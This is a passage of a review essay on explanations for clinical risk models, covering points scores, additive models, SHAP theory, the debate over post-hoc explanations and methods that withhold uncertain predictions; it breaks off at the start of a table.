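Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations. They say these explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", because the listed reasons may not be the actual reasons for the prediction, yet doctors feel they understand the model better. Doctors may also work the reasons into a story that fits what they already believe, and become overconfident. After a mistake, an approximate account of the model could mislead people investigating what went wrong. These claims about how people behave are plausible, but the article reports no experiment of its own to support them.

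Babic and colleagues do not conclude that every clinical model should be transparent. Many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the regulator and the experts who examined the evidence. In the same way, a doctor could trust a black box because it had performed well in a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for more such trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and to stop treating explanations as a strict requirement. For example, they think accuracy matters more than understanding for a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram. By their account, though, most AI-based devices had reached the US market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial.

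Babic and colleagues defend black-box models but want transparent ones when a prediction decides who receives scarce care. They argue that if a hospital uses estimates of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, patients should be able to see the rules in advance, even if the model is somewhat less accurate. They also accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data are well structured and the inputs are meaningful. Many prognostic models use such data, including age, diagnoses and blood tests. The defence of black boxes therefore fits models that use images or genetic sequences better than it fits a typical risk score.

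### How points scores are built

Doctors have used transparent models for decades in the form of points scores. The doctor adds up a few whole numbers, and a table converts the total into a risk. Medical experts devised many of these scores by hand, but an algorithm can also fit one to data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, chooses the points $b_1, \dots, b_p$ by solving

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-y_i\textstyle\sum_j b_j x_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0].$$

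Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the event and −1 if not. The first part is the usual penalty in logistic regression, which grows when the model gives a low risk to patients who had the event or a high risk to patients who did not. The second part adds $\lambda$ for every input that gets any points. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an input stays in the score only if it lowers the average penalty by at least 0.01, which keeps the score short.

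Whole-number points make the score easy to use but hard to fit. Ten inputs allow more than 16 trillion combinations of points. Developers can instead round the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression, but according to Rudin the result tends not to be accurate. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score manually by adding, removing and rounding items. RiskSLIM uses a specialised search that can find the best score, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of inputs.

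A score that Rudin reproduces for predicting rearrest within three years has five items, each worth 1 point or −1. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%, because each point adds 1 to the log-odds. A 20-year-old with two previous arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, which gives a risk of 73.1% if no other item applies. Anyone can check the sum and see which factors the score leaves out.

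### One curve for each input

A points score treats everyone within an age band alike. An additive model is more flexible, because it replaces the points with a curve for each input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

To find a patient's risk, one reads the height of the age curve at the patient's age, does the same for every other input, adds the heights to the baseline $\beta_0$ and converts the total into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

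*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to fit the curves. The software builds a long series of small decision trees, each using only one input and correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. All the trees that use age add up to the age curve. The software repeats this process on random resamples of the patients and averages the results, and the spread among the repetitions gives error bars for each curve. It then shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A height above zero therefore means a higher risk than average, and a researcher can delete one curve without biasing the average prediction.

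Some inputs matter only in combination, so the software can search the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that interact and add the most useful pairs to the model. A reader can still inspect each pair as a coloured map with one input on each axis. Cancer and age were one such pair in a model of deaths from pneumonia. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer the youngest had the highest risk.

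### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

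The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission could have sent home the patients who were surviving because of intensive care.

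The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what else in them might need correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend that hospitals not admit them. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix that by changing a single coefficient.

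Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They fitted an additive model to 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 curves for single variables and 10 terms for pairs of variables. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve also revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because every rate in that range had been entered as zero, the same code as for a missing measurement.

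A person still has to recognise that a curve is misleading and decide what to do about it, and the right decision depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired pneumonia model is suitable for a health insurer that wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but dangerous for a doctor to use in choosing that care. Deleting the asthma curve prevents the worst error, but it does not show how many asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, because the data contain little information about that. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal effects, since adding or removing an input and refitting the model would change some of the other curves.

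The case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern before anyone relies on it, but weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations. The claim that the neural networks had learned the asthma effect is an inference, although a reasonable one. The 2015 paper calls it certain, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), states only a belief that the network had also learned the chest pain effect.

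The researchers also had no SHAP or LIME in the 1990s, so the story compares a readable model with a network that nobody had tried to explain with those methods. SHAP values for all the patients would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor might have raised the same concern. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a similar problem in a network that read chest X-rays and relied on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The additive model would still have been easier to repair, because its asthma effect is in one place.

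Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second additive model to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 inputs. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect in full. For each of three patients, they printed the six terms that raised the risk most, but they acknowledged that six terms could not fully explain a prediction. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the first four terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. Each number on such a list is an exact part of the model's sum, but the list is a summary, much like the output of SHAP.

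### A score for one patient

Suppose an intensive care unit uses a small additive model to estimate the risk of death. The calculation for one invented patient is as follows.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds | Running total | Risk at this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Age | +1.0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Lactate | +1.2 | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| Ventilation | +0.8 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

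The model calculates the risk from these contributions, so they also explain it. They require no reference patients, random copies or search. Putting lactate before age would change the percentages in the middle of the table, but not the contributions or the final risk.

Lactate's contribution can be uncertain even when the model shows it openly. Suppose the developer refits the model on bootstrap samples, and the contribution for this patient has an interval from 0.1 to 2.3. With the other terms held fixed, the total ranges from −1.1 to 1.1, and the risk from about 25% to about 75%. The explanation is still exactly right about the fitted model, which did add 1.2 for lactate, but a different sample of patients could have produced a model in which lactate hardly mattered or mattered almost twice as much.

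The range from 25% to 75% is only a rough guide, because the other terms would rarely stay fixed. Uncertainty in the age and ventilation terms could widen it. But many patients on ventilators have high lactate, so a sample that gives less weight to lactate may give more to ventilation. With 0.1 for lactate and 1.9 for ventilation, the total is still 0 and the risk still 50%. The risk could therefore be fairly stable while the reasons for it change considerably.

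An additive model at least gives the developer an obvious place to show this uncertainty. Caruana and colleagues drew error bars along every curve, extending one standard deviation either way over 100 resamples. They chose the standard deviation over the narrower standard error because this kind of resampling is known to understate how much complex models vary. The bars on the age curve are wide above 90, where there were few patients, so a reader can tell that an apparent drop in risk after 100 is probably not real. The table for Rudin's rearrest score gives a risk of 73.1% with no indication of how uncertain that figure is.

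### When SHAP gives the same answer

If the intensive care unit ran SHAP on its additive model, the result would be nearly the same list. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of input $i$ is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the average value. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* extends this to any model that is a sum of one curve per input. With marginal averaging,

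$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

which is the height of the curve for this patient minus its average height among the reference patients. If the average lactate contribution in the reference group were 0.3, the patient's SHAP value for lactate would be 0.9 instead of 1.2. The result holds however strongly the inputs are correlated. With conditional averaging, it holds only if they are independent. The same paper tested the default Kernel SHAP software on an additive model, and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

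This works only if the software explains the log-odds, because the terms do not add up on the probability scale. The model must also have no interactions, because SHAP splits their effects among the inputs involved, as it did for age and lactate in the earlier example. An input that takes part in several interactions can even get an attribution of zero if their effects cancel. SHAP is therefore guaranteed to recover a model's terms only when the model is simple enough that people could have read them without it.

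### What one explanation can reveal about a complex model

Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a model has useful post-hoc explanations for every case, the model must already be simple. This is close to Rudin's claim, but it also covers methods that do not build a second model. They prove a first version of the conjecture using the definition of an informative explanation mentioned earlier, which compares what the reader knows before and after seeing the explanation.

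Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the reader thinks possible, for example all decision trees. Once the reader sees the patient's predicted risk, only the models that give this patient the same risk remain. Call that set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. After the reader sees the explanation as well, only the models that would also have produced the same explanation remain, and these form $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

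$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

The quantity $R_n$ is called Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one draws $n$ patients at random, labels each 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and looks for the model in the set that best matches the labels. Only a very flexible set can match almost any labels. An informative explanation rules out enough models to limit what the black box could be doing for other patients.

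The definition excludes some explanations that pass other tests. Software that "explained" a 50% risk by repeating the figure would be perfectly faithful and stable, but it would rule out nothing. At the other extreme, if the reader knows that a model is linear, the slopes and prediction for one patient determine the whole model.

SHAP fails the test for decision trees of unlimited depth. It keeps some of the patient's values and replaces the others, so a patient's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output for records that share at least one exact value with the patient. For example, one patient might be aged 71.3 with a lactate of 4.52, and a thousand other patients might share neither value. A deep enough tree can put each of the thousand in a separate box small enough to contain no record with an age of 71.3 or a lactate of 4.52. The tree can then predict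 anything for those thousand patients without changing the first patient's SHAP values, as long as the rest of the tree keeps the average prediction the same.

Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. This is consistent with the result that SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model. For this patient, SHAP recovers only the height of the lactate curve at 4.52, relative to the curve's average. If the curve can jump anywhere, a doctor can't infer anything from that height about the curve at 2 or at 6. By this standard, the advantage of an additive model is its complete curves. A hospital that shows doctors only a list of contributions for each patient loses much of that advantage.

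Explanations can be made informative again if the developer discloses a limit on how complex the model is, or if the software reports something that holds for a whole region around the patient. In the table, a gradient explanation gives the slope of the prediction with respect to each input. An anchor is a rule, such as "age over 70 and lactate over 4", reported with the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same classification as the patient.

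| Explanation | Not informative for | A limit on the model that restores it | An addition that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | A known maximum depth | None proved |
| Gradient | All smooth models | Known limits on the slopes and on how fast they change | A guarantee that the slopes are similar for all nearby cases, if the slopes are also bounded |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | A known maximum depth | A rule with no exceptions |
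| Counterfactual from a local search | Trees of unlimited depth and all smooth models | A known maximum depth, or a known limit on how fast the output changes | Proof that no closer counterfactual exists |

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods are suitable for auditing or regulating high-risk AI unless a developer provides something of this kind.

### What the theorem leaves open

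The proofs about trees assume inputs that vary continuously, so that two patients almost never share an exact value. Many clinical inputs are not continuous. Sex, diabetes and ventilation have only two values each, and about half of all patients share any given patient's sex. The argument about tiny boxes therefore does not carry over directly to them. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid. But their proof requires a sample almost as large as the number of cells, and 20 inputs with two ranges each already produce more than a million cells.

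The definition also classes an explanation only as informative or not, without degrees. SHAP counts as informative once the trees' maximum depth is known, even if that depth is so large that the explanation rules out almost nothing a reader would care about. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, or say how much would be enough in practice. Their negative results also apply to multiple explanations, but the theory does not yet show how many explanations it would take to reveal, for instance, that a simple enough model relies on a misleading asthma effect.

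The theorem also takes the model as given, so it does not account for how uncertain a prediction is. It applies equally to a 50% risk that every plausible model would predict and to a 50% risk that would change to 10% if the model were trained on a new sample. The proofs do not involve patients or doctors. Günther and colleagues think an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough. They argue that presenting an explanation differently cannot add information it lacks.

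The argument for models that are transparent by design is convincing for an auditor, but a doctor treating one patient may want to know only what affected that patient's prediction. If the software shows that a high lactate reading raised the patient's predicted risk the most, a doctor who suspects the blood sample was badly handled can repeat the test. The doctor learns almost nothing about how the model behaves with other patients, but may still correct an error in this patient's record.

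## The view that approximate explanations are worth having

An explanation can be useful even if it leaves most of the model unexplained, for example when it leads a doctor to repeat a suspicious lactate test. The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) make a general case for such benefits in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box and can mislead people, but they deny that an explanation must copy the model's reasoning to be useful. They argue that it can help doctors predict how the model will behave, make better decisions with it, and justify those decisions. They do not separately discuss uncertain predictions, where all three benefits are harder to obtain.

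### Predicting what the model will do

LIME fits its line to the black box's outputs for cases similar to the patient's. Any resemblance between the line and the calculation inside the black box is largely luck. Hatherley and colleagues mainly need the outputs to agree, because they want doctors to have a "functional understanding", which includes knowing how the prediction would change if the inputs changed. They argue that a doctor who knows this can better judge how much weight to give the prediction. They also borrow the philosopher Andrés Páez's comparison with idealised models and thought experiments, which scientists learn from even though they are literally false.

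One weakness of the comparison is that a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it is too large to ignore, while a doctor reading a list of attributions usually can't tell where the approximation becomes too inaccurate. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, from Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), used predictions of reoffending and forest cover rather than clinical ones. Wang and Yin treated understanding a model and recognising its uncertainty as separate goals, so an explanation could help with one and not the other.

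The earlier patients A and B show why that matters. Both had a mean risk of 50%, but the five models' estimates were close together for A and ranged from 10% to 90% for B. Suppose the hospital's model puts both at 50%, its explanation lists lactate first, and the doctor correctly predicts that a normal lactate would lower the estimate to 30%. This shows that the doctor understands the hospital's model, but it is no evidence that the model predicts patients' outcomes accurately. For B, another of the five models might start at 80%, and its estimate might hardly change with lactate.

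The doctor could also enter a normal lactate and see the new risk without any explanation method. An explanation helps the doctor choose which input to try when a record has a hundred of them, and a rough approximation may be good enough for that.

### Deciding better with the model's help

Hatherley and colleagues support the second benefit mainly with a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when heat maps accompanied the model's output. A lesion is either there or not, and the radiologist can inspect the marked region. With a prognosis, the clinician has nothing comparable to inspect, because the outcome has not happened yet.

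If half of all patients like patient A die, 50% was a good estimate whether or not patient A does, so it isn't clear what overruling a wrong prediction would mean in this case. An explanation could still improve the decision by exposing a faulty measurement, but that helps patients whose records contain errors, whether or not their predictions are uncertain.

Heat maps have limits even for images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that they show doctors where to look but not what to see there, so they don't resolve ambiguity in the marked region. They can even add to a doctor's doubts if the model relies on a region that doctors normally ignore, since it might contain a meaningless artefact or a real pattern that nobody has noticed.

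### Justifying a decision

Hatherley and colleagues concede that an explanation may not show that a prediction is correct. They argue that it can still be part of a doctor's evidence for acting on the prediction, especially alongside what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations. These cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, its training data and the cases it is known to handle badly. For patient B, a note that the training data included very few similar patients would probably be more useful than the list of attributions.

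A good justification also doesn't have to be the real reason for a decision. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, saying there is no money for it, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own job. The lack of money is still a good reason to say no. But Hatherley and colleagues admit that such a reason can't reliably guide anyone, because the manager would still say no if the money became available.

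The same can happen on a ward. Suppose the software lists lactate as the main reason for a 50% risk, and a repeat test comes back normal. If the black box's prediction actually depended on something else, the risk will stay near 50% when the doctor enters the new value. A defender of approximate explanations could reply that the doctor has at least found this out, since rerunning a model is much easier than testing a manager's sincerity. This is a good reply, but it means the explanation is a hypothesis to check rather than a justification.

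Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, base their criticism of post-hoc explanations partly on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what actually moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved them. An appeals court, for example, reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and does not usually investigate what moved the judge. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. They don't reliably give good normative reasons either, because fitting a simple model to a complex one is a technical process that takes no account of what is fair or beneficial.

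One of their cases is loosely based on a Stanford algorithm that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Explaining the prediction would not settle whether to tell the patient about it, and an estimate of 50% makes that choice even harder. Whether to raise palliative care depends on what the conversation could offer the patient and what harm it might do if the patient lives for years, and the attributions don't help answer either question.

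### Good on average, poor for the patients in doubt

Suppose an approximation is within 1 percentage point of the black box's risk for 900 of 1,000 patients and off by 20 points for the other 100. Its average error is at most 2.9 points. But if those 100 are the patients whose prognosis is uncertain, and doctors mostly consult the explanation when they are in doubt, the error they encounter is closer to 20 points. Similarly, doctors' accuracy could rise by 5 points on average but fall by 4 points for the hardest tenth of patients, if it rose by 6 points for the rest.

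Whether explanations are worst for uncertain predictions is an empirical question, but averages can hide poor results on hard cases. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a radiology news report, describes a test of seven methods for marking abnormalities on chest X-rays. The best method's overlap with radiologists' reference markings was 24% worse on average than a human benchmark, and the gap was largest for small or complex abnormalities. The parallel is rough, because a small abnormality is not the same as an uncertain prediction, and overlap measures whether a method found the disease, not whether it showed what the network had used.

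Hatherley and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but a defender could reply in two ways. One reply is that an explanation can get the sizes of the attributions wrong and still identify the right input, which is all the doctor needs to recheck a measurement. The other is that software can report how well LIME's line fits near each patient, as its inventors suggested, and warn the doctor when the fit is poor. Both replies narrow the claim, because an approximation can be useful for a doubtful case if its error is known, but may be worse than no explanation if its error is known only on average. Even a good fit would not show that the model's estimate was dependable.

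### The comparison with human experts

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard. The reasons experts give for a judgement often don't match the process that produced it, yet people routinely rely on those reasons in medicine. They can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. Babic and colleagues agree that people's real reasons are often hidden, even from themselves, and compare the mind to a black box. *Position: In Defence of Post-Hoc Explainability* draws the same parallel with experts, but it is about scientific research rather than patient care, and it relies on post-hoc methods only within limits set by empirical validation.

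Grote reports the objection that machines malfunction because of people's bad design choices, so people need to be able to examine the technical details. Another difference between doctors and machines matters more for an uncertain prognosis. A doctor asked about patient B can say, "I think it's the lactate, but I've seen very few patients like her, so I'm not sure." The reason given may be a rationalisation, but the doctor has also warned that the prognosis is uncertain. Standard SHAP and LIME software lists attributions for B just as it does for A, without indicating that B's estimate is less dependable.

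A defender could point out that the predicted risk already expresses aleatoric uncertainty, since 50% means that the outcome could go either way, but the risk can't separate A from B. A better defence is that doctors often don't say when they are unsure, and may be wrong about how sure they should be. Developers can test a model's uncertainty estimates on thousands of patients, while few doctors are ever tested this way. The defence also allows a hospital to add a measure of uncertainty to the explanation, and Grote notes that some explanation methods already report their own. This makes the comparison with doctors fairer, but it supports explanations that include the uncertainty more than the plain lists most software produces.

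### No single cure for opacity

Hatherley and colleagues argue that opacity causes several ethical problems, and they reject the "silver bullet" thesis that it is one problem with one solution. A doctor may lack grounds for accepting a prediction, may fail to notice that it is biased, or may have no rational way to resolve a conflict between the prediction and their own judgment. Explanations can help with some of these problems, while others call for better training, gradual introduction of the software and monitoring after it goes on sale.

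They also suggest ways to limit the harm that explanations can do. The software could make doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. It could also show several explanations or recommendations so that doctors have to think for themselves. For patient B, showing the explanations from all five models might be most informative, because doctors would see the disagreement. Grote doubts that doctors could combine several explanations under normal working conditions. He worries that the extra mental effort would lead to more mistakes, and cites research in which people given too much information struggled to spot errors even in simple models.

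It is sensible not to expect one measure to solve every problem, but this makes the defence of approximate explanations harder to test, because whenever explanations fail at something, a defender can say that training or monitoring should handle it. To show that explanations are worth having, a study would need to compare doctors who had training, monitoring and explanations with doctors who had only training and monitoring.

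### How far simple models can replace black boxes

There would be no need to approximate a black box if a simple model could do the same job. Grote thinks transparent design is the most promising response to opacity, but he doubts its strong form, which would use only simple models such as regressions and decision trees. He thinks a simple model is unlikely to match a neural network in the cases where the network performs extremely well, which mostly involve medical images. He prefers a moderate form that builds readable parts into a neural network.

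Grote's main example is a model that classifies breast lesions as malignant or benign. It compares parts of a mammogram with typical lesion edges, learned partly from radiologists' markings, and shows the doctor which regions it compared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, radiologists scored 0.91 and the model scored about 0.84. He notes that nobody has shown how the model compares with an unconstrained network, or whether it prevents more errors than existing explanation methods.

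Grote also finds the border between the two approaches blurry. Developers can build a map of important regions into the last layers of a network or add it afterwards, and it isn't obvious that this choice affects how faithful the map is. A rule against all post-hoc explanations would therefore depend on where the network ends. He also wonders whether comparison with typical cases would work where medical knowledge is incomplete, and suggests predicting the progression of a disease as a test. If a patient resembled none of the typical cases, the prediction would be hard to explain by comparison, though the software could report the poor match as a warning.

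These doubts about simple models matter less for ordinary risk scores. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point to a readable stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Although they defend research on explanations, they advise developers to use a simple transparent model whenever possible. The case for approximate explanations is therefore strongest where a black box clearly performs better, and that advantage must be shown for each prognostic task.

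### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue instead for relying on rigorous validation where people now rely on explanations. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but not for judging a single prediction. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case makes sense, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. Hatherley and colleagues cite the same article for the point that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should believe it.

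Grote describes a similar argument by the philosopher Alex John London. London would judge clinical models by the same standards as other interventions, preferably in randomised trials, because doctors often discover that a treatment works before anyone knows why. Grote replies that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Grote adds that good overall performance may not show whether a model is reliable for an individual patient.

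This last objection is serious for uncertain predictions because validation results are averages too. A hospital could test the model separately on patients like B, about whom several models disagree. But predictions for these patients are often uncertain because there are few such patients. If a validation study of 5,000 patients includes 50 like B and 25 of them die, the observed risk is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%. That supports the model's average for the group but doesn't show which of the 50 had a much higher or lower risk. Still, it is a measured result with a stated margin of error, which a list of attributions does not provide.

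Cinà and colleagues think there is no need to choose between validation and explanation. Thorough validation should be standard, and explanations can help before it starts, for example by showing that a model is clinically implausible and not worth testing in a trial. They also think the objection to explaining single cases applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. When the explanation uses variables such as glucose and body mass index, a doctor can check whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction, weigh them against other evidence and report a problem that may affect other patients.

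This is a good argument for explaining predictions based on patient records, as most risk scores are. However, the doctor's check detects strange reasons, not uncertain estimates. A high lactate is a medically sensible reason for a raised risk in both A and B, so both explanations would pass the check, although B's estimate is much less dependable.

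## The view that only confident predictions should be explained

Patients A and B both have a predicted risk of 50%, but five models agreed about A and disagreed widely about B. The lists of reasons for the two predictions look much the same. One response is to stop showing the list for patients like B. The argument for doing so builds on the earlier point from Zhu and colleagues that an explanation describes the model, and the model can behave almost arbitrarily where it had too little training data.

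Suppose a hospital's training data include no patient with a lactate above 8, and a new patient has a lactate of 12. A decision tree would treat 12 like 8, while a logistic regression would extend the slope fitted at lower values. SHAP could describe both models correctly and still give lactate a much larger attribution for the regression than for the tree. No patient's outcome supports one attribution over the other, so the attribution the doctor sees would depend on which method the developer chose.

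This argument applies only to epistemic uncertainty, so it gives no reason to hide an explanation of patient A's 50% prediction. "Confident" therefore can't simply mean "far from 50%".

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that an explanation that varies arbitrarily across similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. The paper applies this argument to post-hoc methods in general, on the grounds that their instability is unavoidable. Supporters of selective explanation, who would explain a prediction only when it is confident enough, limit the argument to patients with less confident predictions.

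### Three policies for an uncertain patient

If the software doesn't explain B's prediction in the usual way, it could show the doctor the 50% risk without reasons, withhold the risk as well, or give another kind of explanation, such as a similar patient who had a different outcome.

Showing the risk without the list of reasons is the smallest change, but the argument above makes it hard to defend. If the model had too little data for the reasons to mean much, its 50% estimate is just as doubtful. Removing the misleading reasons would still leave that estimate, so the doctor would at least need a warning beside it.

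Some clinical software already withholds its risk score in some cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Before calculating a risk, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients who did and did not develop sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. In more than 6 million time windows from two US healthcare systems, it did this for about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with it. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. That network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data,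 so withholding scores may not explain the whole difference.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the introduction of COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. It shows that a hospital can use a model that sometimes gives no answer, but it did not test explanations or compare COMPOSER with a version that always gave an answer.

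*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding both the prediction and its explanation for a different reason. Its software, REX, scores the quality of the explanation and shows the user neither if the score is too low. Even a confident prediction can therefore be withheld because its explanation is poor. This makes sense if the doctor must be able to justify every decision, but it could also hide an accurate warning that a patient is likely to die.

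Other software flags uncertain patients but still gives reasons for their predictions. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few examples from real prognosis, a system that predicts death in hospital among intensive care patients with sepsis. The system uses conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new patient would be among earlier patients who died and among those who survived. At the 90% confidence level, it rules out an outcome if fewer than about 10% of the earlier patients with that outcome looked more unusual. If it can rule out neither death nor survival, it flags the patient for a doctor to review. It flagged 29.4% of 4,187 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and 38.6% of 10,362 patients from other hospitals. It also gives doctors a list of risk factors from SHAP.

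The leading factors did little to distinguish flagged patients who survived from those who died. At the first hospital, the software flagged 1,012 patients who survived and 217 who died. The median of their lowest lactate readings was 1.4 in both groups, and the median severity-of-illness score was 55 for survivors and 58 for those who died. Among patients whose outcome the software predicted correctly, the median severity scores were 39 and 78. Some of the similarity among flagged patients is expected, because the software flags patients with middling predicted risks, who tend to have middling values. Even so, the list of leading factors would usually not help a doctor settle a doubtful case.

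Of the 1,229 flagged patients, 17.7% died, which is far below 50% and close to the 16.5% rate among all the patients. If the model's average prediction for the flagged patients was about right, their SHAP values on the probability scale would add up to only about 0.01 on average. This kind of conformal flag also doesn't separate patients like A from patients like B, so a hospital could not use it alone to withhold only the explanations that lack supporting data.

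### Choosing the explanation by the type of uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues combine withholding explanations with switching between types of explanation. Their software first measures epistemic uncertainty. If it is high, the software rejects the explanation and reports that the model lacks training, which they count as an explanation. If it is low, the software gives a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and attributions when aleatoric uncertainty is low. Patient B would get no ordinary explanation, patient A would get a counterfactual, and a patient whose risk all five models put at 3% would get a SHAP chart.

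They switch because a small change in the record may change the prediction where similar patients have different outcomes. A list of attributions might then need many inputs and still be ambiguous, while there is likely to be a very similar case with a different outcome. They tested this on ten small public datasets, the largest with fewer than 600 records. Four were medical (breast cancer, heart disease, liver disease and Parkinson's disease), but none involved prognosis. The others included datasets on types of wine and glass. In each run, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 70% of the records and explained its predictions for the other 30%. The classifier predicts the most common class among the seven most similar training cases.

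For SHAP, they measured how much the attributions $\phi$ changed when the input changed slightly:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\| \le 0.1} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The paper measures stability with a local Lipschitz value, estimated from 30 altered copies of each record. If a copy at a distance of 0.05 from the original has attributions that differ by 0.10, the ratio is 2. A higher value means a less stable explanation. A positive correlation therefore means that SHAP became less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rose, even though the paper labels these correlations "robustness".

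For counterfactuals, they measured the distance to the nearest training case whose label differed from the prediction. A negative correlation means this case tended to be closer when aleatoric uncertainty was higher. The table gives the rank correlations for the medical datasets, for two of their four uncertainty measures. The neighbour measure uses the labels and distances of the seven closest cases. The ensemble measure is the average entropy described earlier, from a forest of 100 decision trees. The SHAP columns leave out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

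| Dataset | Counterfactual distance, neighbour measure | Counterfactual distance, ensemble measure | SHAP instability, neighbour measure | SHAP instability, ensemble measure |
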